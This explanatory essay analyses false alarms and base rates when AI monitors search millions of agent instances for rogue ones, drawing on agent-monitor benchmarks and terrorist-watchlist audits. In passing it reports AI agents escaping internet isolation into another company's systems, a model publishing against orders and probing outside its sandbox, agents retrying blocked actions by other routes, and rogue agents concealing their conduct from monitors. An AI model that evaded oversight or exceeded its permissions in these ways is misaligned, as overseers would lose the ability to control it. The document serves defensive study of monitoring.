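# False alarms and base rates when AI defenders search for rare rogue AI instances

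## The task of finding a few rogue AI instances among many

A company that offers an AI model runs many copies of it at once. Each copy, called an instance, has its own task, memory and permissions. One instance may be repairing a web shop while another instance of the same model sorts invoices for a hospital. Many instances work as agents, meaning they act over minutes or hours (running code, sending messages, moving files) without a person approving each step.

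Nearly all of the work that AI agents do is presumably harmless. A few instances, though, might use access that nobody gave them, copy themselves to another machine or hide what they are doing. No human staff could read the logs of a million agents to find these instances, so one proposal is to have other AI systems find and stop them. Those systems could mistakenly leave a rogue instance running or halt one that was doing what its operator wanted. How often each mistake happens depends on how good the detector is and how rare rogue instances are.

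### What counts as rogue

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, wanted to know whether the agents at work inside AI companies could start one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and told it how they monitor those models.

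METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. This judgment about what agents could do doesn't measure how often they did it. It also comes from a voluntary exercise in which any company could have withdrawn silently and METR let all of them redact non-public information.

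METR's definition concerns a set of agents, but a system that searches a large population has to judge each agent individually. Here, a rogue instance is therefore one that acts outside human knowledge or permission in a way its operators would stop if they knew. The last condition matters because operators don't know most of what a busy agent does. An agent that opens a settings file nobody mentioned is acting without anyone's knowledge, but its operator wouldn't mind. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes behavior that operators would object to. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation got around their isolation from the internet and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

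An instance can do damage without being rogue. An accounting agent that pays a bill twice because it misread the invoice is faulty, but it has acted within its permissions, and its operator needs to correct or replace it. An agent that writes phishing emails on a fraudster's instructions is being misused. The fraudster is its operator, knows what it is doing, and has no wish to stop it. Somebody has to deal with the fraudster, because shutting down that one instance achieves little if the fraudster can start another a minute later.

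Some behavior is hard to classify as rogue or not. OpenAI described an internal evaluation in which a new model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, it followed the benchmark's instructions and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

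Taken literally, the definition makes this instance rogue, at least for the length of one post, because it published something against orders and its operators would have stopped it. But it had two conflicting sets of instructions, and following the wrong one looks more like a fault than an escape. The same OpenAI account gives some reason to consider it rogue anyway. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment in which it was supposed to work). The number of rogue instances to find therefore depends on where an auditor draws the line in such cases.

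### Defenders, and the idea of AI systems policing each other

A defender, which some authors call an "enforcer", is an AI system that looks for rogue instances and can flag, pause or shut them down. It examines the record of what an instance did and, where it has access, the instance's written reasoning or the activity inside the model. It then assigns the instance a level of suspicion and flags it if that level passes a set threshold.

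A flag alone does fairly little harm, since it leads only to a closer look. A pause does more harm because it stops work, though the instance can usually resume afterwards. Shutting an instance down may destroy unfinished work and break whatever depended on it. If the instance was not rogue, this is a wrongful shutdown. A false alarm leads to a wrongful shutdown only if a person or system responds by shutting the instance down, so the harm from false alarms depends a good deal on whether the defender may do this based on its own flag.

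The idea that AI systems might police each other draws on political philosophy and anthropology. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, developed it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems are subject to evolution because they differ from one another, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. In his view, competition will favour "selfish" systems, which propagate themselves at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He doubts that training can remove them all, because a system that understands its situation can behave well during tests and differently afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road.

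Hendrycks therefore looks for an institution that could restrain selfish systems from outside. He borrows the idea of a "reverse dominance hierarchy" from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, in which the ordinary members of a group band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Weapons help because they let a slight person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks likens this arrangement to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. His "AI Leviathan" would be a coalition of cooperating AI systems that acts against defectors with human help.

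Rules and incentives may keep some AI systems from turning malicious, but Hendrycks thinks the best protection against those that already have is a coalition able to act against them. He also wants developers to build the technical means for this cooperation early. The internet began as an academic tool with no thought for security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for that.

His targets differ somewhat from the rogue instances defined above. He names selfish AIs and AIs directed by malicious actors, so his coalition would also pursue misused instances. A system can also be selfish in his sense with everyone's permission. For example, a companion app whose lonely users refuse to let it be switched off would be spreading its own design without breaking any rules.

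Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition has weaknesses. It works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power may concentrate in a few AI systems, as wealth does among people. Highly robust systems might be hard to destroy. The defenders might also collude against humans, so he insists that the coalition can't be fully independent of people, though he concedes that people may have little to offer advanced AI systems in return. He claims only that a group of AI systems with differing goals is plausibly less risky than one powerful system.

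Hendrycks's discussion of the Leviathan also leaves open how the coalition would recognise a rogue instance, which it must do before it can act. A bully in a small band of people is easy to identify because everybody knows him, but a rogue instance in a population of a million has every reason to look like the others. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks gives grounds for thinking that recognition will be hard. He writes that in a large population, people are less likely to turn off the few AI systems able to conceal their conduct, so concealment tends to become more common over time. If he is right, a disproportionate number of the rogues still running at any moment will have already evaded a check. He suggests that neural networks could inspect other neural networks for undesirable functions, but he gives no estimate of how often such an inspector would be wrong.

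Early forms of the defender were in use by late 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring over the company's own models, from detectors that read a model's internal activity to human responders. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models.

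SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports on commercial software from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike that finds the AI agents running inside a firm and shuts down those its security team has not approved. CrowdStrike later added an AI Kill Switch, which lets a security team terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. But checking agents against an approved list is much easier than finding rogue ones, and the list can't reliably identify rogues, since an employee's unapproved coding assistant may be harmless and an approved agent can go rogue.

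Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga is in the same business as CrowdStrike, so Parnes may have reasons to play down a kill switch. But CrowdStrike itself describes agents whose behaviour is "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity", which lends his view some support.

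Public evidence covers the speed of interventions better than their accuracy. Raj reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but CIOL points out that OpenAI has given no figures on how many false alerts have led to interventions. A fast cutoff makes a correct decision more valuable, but it also makes a wrong one take effect sooner.

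### One million instances, one hundred rogues

Suppose that 1,000,000 instances are running and 100 of them are rogue, numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the screened population that is rogue, which here is 0.01%, or one instance in 10,000. A defender examines every instance once and either flags it or leaves it alone.

Each examination has one of four outcomes:

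- A caught rogue is a rogue instance that the defender flags.
- A missed rogue is a rogue instance that the defender leaves alone.
- A false alarm is a harmless instance that the defender flags.
- The remaining instances are harmless ones that the defender correctly leaves alone.

In this count, "harmless" means only "not rogue". The faulty accounting agent and the fraudster's phishing agent both count as harmless, though they may still need to be corrected or shut down for other reasons.

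Three measures summarise the outcomes. Recall is the share of rogue instances that the defender flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless instances that the defender flags. Precision is the share of flagged instances that are rogue, which is what the owner of a flagged instance would most want to know.

Now give the defender a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Applied to the million instances, it produces these results:

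| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogue | 99 caught | 1 missed | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correctly left alone | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The table assumes a true list of the 100 rogues, which no real operator has. A missed rogue and an instance correctly left alone look the same to the operator, because the defender does nothing in both cases. To measure recall, operators therefore usually have to plant rogues and see how many the defender finds. Precision is easier to check in the field, since investigators can examine the flagged instances and count the rogues, provided they can recognize them. In this example they would examine 10,098 instances and find 99 rogues, a precision of just under 1%.

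## Why most alarms are false when the target is rare

The detector in the running example flags only 1% of harmless instances, yet about 99 of every 100 flags it raises are false alarms. This is because there are almost 10,000 harmless instances for every rogue one, so even a small error rate on the harmless instances produces far more flags than catching nearly all the rogue ones does.

### Precision as a formula

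The count from the example works for any population. N is the number of instances, b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate.

1. The population contains N × b rogue instances, and the defender flags N × b × r of them.
2. It also contains N × (1 − b) harmless instances, and the defender flags N × (1 − b) × f of them.
3. Precision is the number of flagged rogues divided by the number of all flags. N appears in every term, so it cancels.

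**precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)**

With b = 0.0001, r = 0.99 and f = 0.01, precision is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.0098. Because N cancels, population size does not affect precision. A company with ten times as many instances and the same share of rogues gets ten times as many alarms, and the same proportion of them are false.

The formula is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that a given instance is rogue are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by r / f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 99, so the odds become 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101.

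For at least half of the alarms to be true, there must be no more false alarms than caught rogues. A defender that catches all 100 rogues can raise at most 100 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless instances, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. If it catches fewer rogues, the limit is lower. As a rule of thumb, when rogues are rare, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate before an alarm is as likely to be true as false.

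The table applies the formula to the running example with different error rates.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 99% recall | Precision at 100% recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.50% | 0.98% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 83% | 91% | 91% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision. At a 1% false-positive rate, catching the last rogue raises precision from 0.98% to 0.99%. Because recall can't exceed 100%, a detector that already catches most rogues can gain very little precision by catching the rest, whereas its false-positive rate can in principle keep falling by factors of ten. Recall still determines how many rogues stay running.

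### The base-rate fallacy

In this setting, the base-rate fallacy means mistaking recall for precision. For example, someone who hears that a detector catches 99% of rogues may well conclude that a flagged instance is 99% likely to be rogue.

Computer security researcher Stefan Axelsson brought the problem to the attention of his field. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. These numbers match the running example, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson wrote that this result surprised him too.

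His subject was intrusion detection, meaning software that reads a computer system's logs and raises an alarm when somebody seems to have broken in. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that:

- the site writes about 1,000,000 log records a day
- it suffers about two attempted intrusions a day
- each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records

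Twenty records in a million then belong to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If ten records make up one "event", the site has 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions.

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 events, this site gets about one false alarm a day. Two-thirds of its alarms are then true if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are true if it catches 70% of them. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson therefore put the required false-positive rate at about 1 in 100,000. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, because almost any number of false alarms looks small next to the huge number of harmless events.

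This requirement depends on a judgment about people as well as on arithmetic. Axelsson believed that a security officer who found most alarms to be false would soon ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the longer version of his paper, cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

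The longer version also compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so somewhere between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been true. A few came close to the requirement, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation was too easy, because its harmless traffic seemed to vary little between training and testing, but he couldn't obtain the data to check.

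He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and he thought that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would be as hard as proving they could. The arithmetic holds for any base rate, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 is specific to his hypothetical site.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one event. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and a defender that checks each action separately has many chances to be wrong about the same instance. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls. At that threshold, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 69%, so the errors clustered somewhat.

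Suppose a defender checks 100 actions per instance and flags the whole instance if any action is flagged. If the errors are independent, keeping the false-positive rate to 1 in 10,000 instances requires a rate of about 1 in a million actions. The per-action rate can be somewhat higher if false alarms cluster in the same instances. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per action, per session or per instance.

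### Why accuracy and the ROC curve give no warning

Accuracy is the share of all instances that a defender classifies correctly. In the running example it is 99%. A defender that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would be right about all 999,900 harmless instances and wrong only about the 100 rogues.

Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and the ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen rogue scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless instance, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 is a perfect ranking.

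The ROC curve plots recall, which is measured only on rogues, against the false-positive rate, which is measured only on harmless instances. The curve is therefore the same whether rogues make up half of the population or one in 10,000, and you can't tell from the area under it that most alarms would be false.

The area also depends almost entirely on thresholds that a defender of a million instances could never use. False-positive rates below 1 in 10,000 occupy the leftmost ten-thousandth of the plot, so catching every rogue in that range rather than none changes the area by at most 0.0001. Two detectors whose published areas match to three decimal places could therefore differ greatly in the only range this defender can use.

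*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar criticism of F1, a common score that combines precision and recall. Benchmark designers set the share of misuse far higher than it would be in any deployment, which raises precision, so a monitor's F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to its performance in deployment.

The same paper points out that coarse scores limit how low a monitor's false alarm rate can go. If a monitor gives its highest score to 1% of harmless runs, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 1% of harmless runs. A language model that rates suspicion from 0 to 10 could easily reach this limit long before its false alarm rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

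### The arithmetic applied to detectors of misbehaving agents

Most published tests of agent monitors use a far higher share of bad examples than a deployed monitor would encounter. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven such evaluations. In the test sets that mixed good and bad examples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and no evaluation varied that share. The audit wasn't a systematic review and may have missed some work.

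A hijacked agent is one that has read planted instructions, for instance in an email or on a web page, and now works for whoever planted them. It counts as rogue in the sense used here because its operator would stop it if they found out.

Abbasi and his co-authors then built their own detectors and calculated how they would perform when attacks are rare. One detector uses the tools that an agent called and simple features such as session length. They tested it on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, with a threshold chosen beforehand to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.879. In the test, it flagged 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of the others.

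At a 2% attack rate, this gives a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. At 0.1%, the precision is 0.0040. At the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000, it would be about 0.0004, or one true alert in 2,500. Abbasi and colleagues do not report that last figure, which is calculated from the measured rates.

A small neural network that reads the order of the tool calls did better, with an area of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238 at a 2% attack rate. Its area was 0.057 higher and its precision was three times as high, an increase that can't be calculated from the areas alone.

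The same study tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. With an open Llama model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones on AgentDojo, a second benchmark. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of the sessions it flagged would be hijacked ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, and that share would rise to 32%.

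This is weak evidence that stronger models will solve the problem, because the Claude version's good false-positive rate didn't carry over to AgentDrift. There it flagged 31% of the sessions that weren't attacked, and its precision fell to 0.054, slightly below the Llama version's. AgentDrift's sessions came from a Llama model, which may have given the Llama monitor an advantage.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) deals with something closer to a rogue instance in the ordinary sense. It defines a rogue agent as one whose actions depart from its authorised task in ways that cause or risk harm, such as copying secrets to an outside server or installing a hidden way back into a system. Language models wrote the sessions, based on 127 incident patterns, and the paper measures how well several monitors could spot the rogue ones.

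Their main monitor, a GPT-4.1-mini model that reads each step, caught 95.4% of rogue sessions and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. They calculated that its precision would be about 0.60 if 8.1% of sessions were rogue, as in their larger test set. They call that share realistic, and even conservative compared with the failure rates in other benchmarks. But the failure rate in a test designed to expose failures is a poor estimate of the share of rogues in a live population.

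If 1 in 10,000 instances is rogue, the same monitor's precision works out to about 0.0017. In the running example, it would catch about 95 rogues and raise about 56,000 false alarms.

A version based on OpenAI's o4-mini was more cautious. It caught 88% of rogue sessions and flagged 0.9% of clean ones. Felicia and her co-authors write that its alarms are almost certainly correct, with a precision of 0.99. That is true of their test, in which half of the sessions were rogue. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the monitor's precision would be about 0.90 if 8.1% of sessions were rogue and just under 0.01 if 1 in 10,000 were.

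Detectors of ordinary failures show the same pattern. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set of runs of which 87% were failures. Its combined detector has a recall of 0.632 and a false-positive rate of 10%, so the paper estimates that the detector's precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. The paper recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts the staff can handle.

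The table compares these detectors. Its last column shows each detector's precision, calculated from the published error rates on the assumption that those rates would stay the same in a much larger population.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a higher base rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, combined detector | 63% | 10% | 25% (at 5%) | 0.06% |
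| Abbasi and colleagues, tools and simple features | 77% | 19% | 7.6% (at 2%) | 0.04% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, order of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 24% (at 2%) | 0.15% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% (at 2%) | 0.23% |
| Felicia and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 5.6% | 60% (at 8.1%) | 0.17% |
| Felicia and colleagues, o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 90% (at 8.1%) | 0.97% |

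Some detectors raised no false alarms in testing. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors predict, from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps, whether it will later act unethically. It mentions the base-rate fallacy and reports precision at a base rate of 8%. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical cases, but its precision was 0.349, meaning about 65% of its alarms were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, for a precision of 1.000, but missed 31% of the unethical cases.

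To count as useful under the benchmark, a monitor had to miss at most 25% of cases and have a precision of at least 70%. No model met both conditions. The 8% is a stand-in taken from the share of user queries that are malicious, and the paper acknowledges that the share of misbehaving models may differ.

A precision of 1.000 doesn't show that GPT-5.4's false-positive rate is zero. The benchmark has 1,000 action sequences in total, and even a monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.3%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that would reduce its precision to about 2%. StepShield's 0.9% false-positive rate for o4-mini also comes from a small sample, with one false alarm in 108 clean sessions.

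To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. None of these tests of agent monitors used nearly that many. They can therefore rule out detectors that are too error-prone for a population of a million, but can't confirm that any detector is good enough.

### Harmless instances that look rogue

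A single false-positive rate averages over all harmless instances, but some, called hard negatives, are much easier to mistake for rogues. For example, a company might ask an agent to attack the company's servers to find weaknesses, or to delete an old database.

Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector based on tools and simple features flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard negatives. The 0.076 reported above is for a mixture in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. Precision can thus vary threefold while the base rate stays the same.

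StepShield's main monitor shows a larger gap. It flagged 5.6% of the clean sessions in the small test but 36.4% in a larger set, where it also caught fewer rogues. Felicia and colleagues treat 5.6% as the fair estimate because they think the way they generated the larger set made it artificially hard for this monitor. That may be right for typical work, but a defender that examines every instance will also encounter hard cases, and nobody has measured how common those are.

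Even a few hard negatives can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose the defender in the running example has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary instances and still catches 99 rogues. If 1% of the harmless instances are hard negatives and the defender flags 10% of those, it raises about 99 false alarms on ordinary instances and about 1,000 on hard negatives. Its precision drops from about 50% to about 8%, and reducing false alarms on ordinary instances further would barely raise it.

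Coding agents already do things that look like attacks. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, reports what the company's software blocked on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocks that AI agents triggered came from rules against stealing credentials, and 28.8% came from rules against suspicious ways of running programs.

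Many of the credential blocks came from a rule against decrypting the passwords and other secrets that a browser stores. One widely used add-on for coding agents decrypts them to automate a browser session. Sophos considers that almost certainly benign, though the same command from an intruder would be alarming. Another rule, more than five years old, flags a command format that attackers used to disguise malicious scripts. AI agents now write commands in a similar style, so Sophos has had to adjust the rule.

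In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. After trying several variations, Codex switched to a second tool that attackers also often misuse, and Sophos blocked that too. According to Sophos, switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

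This makes persistence, which counted against OpenAI's model in the NanoGPT case, weaker evidence that an agent is rogue. If many harmless agents are also persistent, a defender that relies on persistence will flag many of them.

Sophos's figures cover only one week and its own customers. They can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate because they don't include the number of agents that set off no rule. Sophos also couldn't confirm that everything it saw was harmless. In one case, the coding tool Cursor tried to add a script to the programs that start with Windows, and Sophos didn't have the script's contents.

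The company argues that some of these rules should keep blocking, because decrypting stored passwords is risky whoever does it. That is reasonable for a rule meant to stop dangerous actions, but the same block is still a false alarm for a defender that wants to know whether the instance is rogue.

Harmless work also changes over time, and a detector's false-positive rate may change with it. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from their detector, as if every tool were new, the share of non-attacked sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%. They advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

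### What a weak alarm is good for

A detector with a precision of 1% can still be useful. In the running example, an instance has a 0.01% chance of being rogue before the check and a 0.98% chance after a flag. A flagged instance is still probably harmless, but it is about a hundred times more likely to be rogue than an unchecked one.

The flagged instances include 99 rogues, while the same number of instances picked at random would include about one. Among the unflagged instances, about one in a million is rogue. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because just one in 10,000 instances was rogue to begin with, but an investigator can still search only the flagged 1% of the population and miss almost no rogues.

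If the defender shut down every instance it flagged, it would wrongly shut down about 101 instances for each rogue it stopped. That could still be worth it if a missed rogue did enormous damage and a wrongful shutdown did very little. Usually, though, it would make more sense to investigate first, by reading more of the instance's record or asking its operator what the instance was supposed to do.

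Axelsson would object that people stop looking when nearly every alarm is false. This is a serious problem if the 10,098 flags go to human staff, who would need about 1,700 hours to spend ten minutes on each flag. Boredom would not be a problem for an AI system doing the first review, but the system would make its own mistakes, possibly on the same instances that the original detector got wrong.

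The hundredfold gain also depends on the detector, because it comes from a likelihood ratio of 99. Most of the measured detectors have a much lower ratio. Calculated from the published rates, it is about 4 for Abbasi and colleagues' detector based on tools and simple features, and about 17 for StepShield's main monitor. The o4-mini version reaches about 98, but that figure depends on a single false alarm.

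StepShield also tested a set of 847 fixed rules that caught 86% of rogue sessions and flagged 78% of clean ones. The rules' likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so an investigator who followed their flags would do little better than one who picked instances at random.

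## What terrorist watchlists and mass surveillance showed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used watchlists and mass surveillance to look for a few plotters among hundreds of millions of travellers and phone users. Critics predicted that false leads would overwhelm investigators. Audits, court rulings and leaked documents have since provided figures for at least five of these programmes, which support the critics on some points but not others.

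### The critics' prediction

In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2006) imagined a system that searches Americans' emails, phone calls and purchases for signs of a plot. He assumed that it wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless events and misses 1 in 1,000 real signs. He estimated that Americans produce about a trillion such events a year, and supposed that ten of them were terrorists plotting. The system would raise about 27 million false alarms a day, which adds up to about a billion for every plot it found. If it wrongly flagged only one event in a million, the police would have about 2,750 false alarms a day to investigate.

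Schneier did not object to data mining itself. He wrote that credit card companies use it well because many thieves follow a recognisable pattern, fraud affects about 1% of US cards each year, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. One reader of his blog complained that the comparison was rigged because Schneier counted whole cards in one case and single events in the other. The complaint is fair, since fraud would look much rarer if he had counted purchases, just as an AI agent's misconduct looks rarer per action than per instance. But it does not affect his point about the consequences of a false alarm.

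A calculation in Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) counts people instead. It assumes a system that flags 90% of terrorists and 1 in 100,000 other people, or 3,000 innocent people among 300 million Americans. About 23% of the people flagged would be terrorists. The post dismisses the system as useless for finding terrorists because 23% is well below a coin flip. One reader rightly objected to the comparison with a coin. Any investigator would be glad to have a list of 3,900 names that included 900 terrorists. The more serious objection is that perhaps no one could build a system that accurate.

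*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by IBM chief scientist Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute, gave a reason to think that nobody could build a reliable terrorist detector. Jonas and Harper pointed out that fraud detectors learn from thousands of known frauds a year, whereas there are only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently. Without examples to learn from, a detector can only look for unusual behaviour. It therefore flags harmless eccentrics, and terrorists can avoid it by acting as normally as possible.

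Their evidence was a list drawn up in the days after the attacks by Hank Asher, the owner of an information service called Seisint. He searched his databases for people in America with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, such as ethnicity and religion, and got 1,200 names, including those of five of the hijackers.

Jonas and Harper call this a false-positive rate above 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the people on the list were innocent. In the terms used here, the list's precision was 0.4%, and its false-positive rate was about 4 in a million. A name on it was more than 60,000 times as likely to belong to a hijacker as a name picked at random from 300 million people. Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already public knowledge, so the result is less remarkable than it would have been in August 2001. Jonas and Harper argue that a search of this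 kind would almost certainly fail without such knowledge.

They recommended starting from known suspects and following their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were suspects before the attacks and lived in the United States under their own names. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days to open a case.

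### The US terrorist watchlist

A watchlist starts from known suspects, so it should avoid the worst of the base-rate problem. In 2003 the US government merged at least a dozen lists into one, which the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center maintains. Agencies nominate people whom they reasonably suspect of links to terrorism. Airlines, border officers, consulates and traffic police check names against parts of the list and call the centre when a name seems to match.

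The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audited the centre in 2007. By the centre's count, officials were screening about 270 million people a month. Between December 2003 and May 2007 the centre recorded more than 99,000 calls about possible matches:

- In 53.4% of calls, the person was the one on the list.
- In 43.4%, the person was somebody else.
- In the remaining 3.2%, the centre couldn't tell and passed the case to the FBI.

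If officials had screened 270 million people in every month of that period, the wrong matches would come to roughly one in 260,000 screenings. Even at that low rate, almost half of the calls were false alarms. The true rate of false matches was higher, because airlines and agencies were supposed to dismiss obvious mismatches before calling. JURIST's *GAO report highlights terrorism watch list errors* (2006) quotes an earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. That audit also found that about half of tens of thousands of potential matches were mistaken.

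A correct match shows only that a person is on the list, not that they are a terrorist. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2007), officials had about 53,000 encounters with people on the list, some of whom they met many times. They arrested some and refused others entry, but most often they questioned the person and let them go because they lacked evidence to justify anything more. GAO also reported that the agencies generally agreed the list had helped, partly because investigators learned from each encounter where a suspect was and what they were doing. The audit doesn't give the number of people on the list who were terrorists, so nobody can calculate the list's precision in that sense.

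In 2006 and 2007 the centre reviewed the No Fly list, the part of the watchlist that bars people from boarding aircraft, and concluded that it should shrink from 71,872 records to 34,230. Most of the removed records were to move to a list that leads only to extra screening, but 5,086 were for people who belonged on neither list. The inspector general's staff then tested 105 records that had passed the centre's routine checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. They found virtually none in 15 records from the No Fly review, which had been far more thorough. But the centre was adding over 20,000 records a month and couldn't review them all with the same care.

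The watchlist system also missed people. The inspector general found 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that had not reached the officials who needed them. GAO reported that some people on the No Fly list had got through the airlines' checks and flown to or from the United States, and that some of the aircraft had to divert.

One wrongful listing reached trial. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, and held her for about two hours because she was on the No Fly list. The State Department later revoked her visa. In *Ibrahim v. DHS*, the government conceded that she was no threat, and a federal judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had listed her by mistake. The agent had misread the instructions on the nomination form and ticked the wrong boxes. He learned of his error only when her lawyers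 questioned him in 2013, almost nine years after he filled in the form.

Ibrahim was correctly matched to a record that was wrong, so a lower false-positive rate in matching names would not have helped her. No statistical detector was involved in her case. Unlike a chance mismatch, an error in a record spreads to every agency that copies it.

The government changed its approach after a highly publicized miss. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who was not on the watchlist, tried to blow up Northwest Flight 253 with a bomb hidden in his underwear. The intelligence agencies had information about him but hadn't linked it, so nobody had nominated him for the list, according to GAO testimony reproduced in beSpacific's *GAO*.

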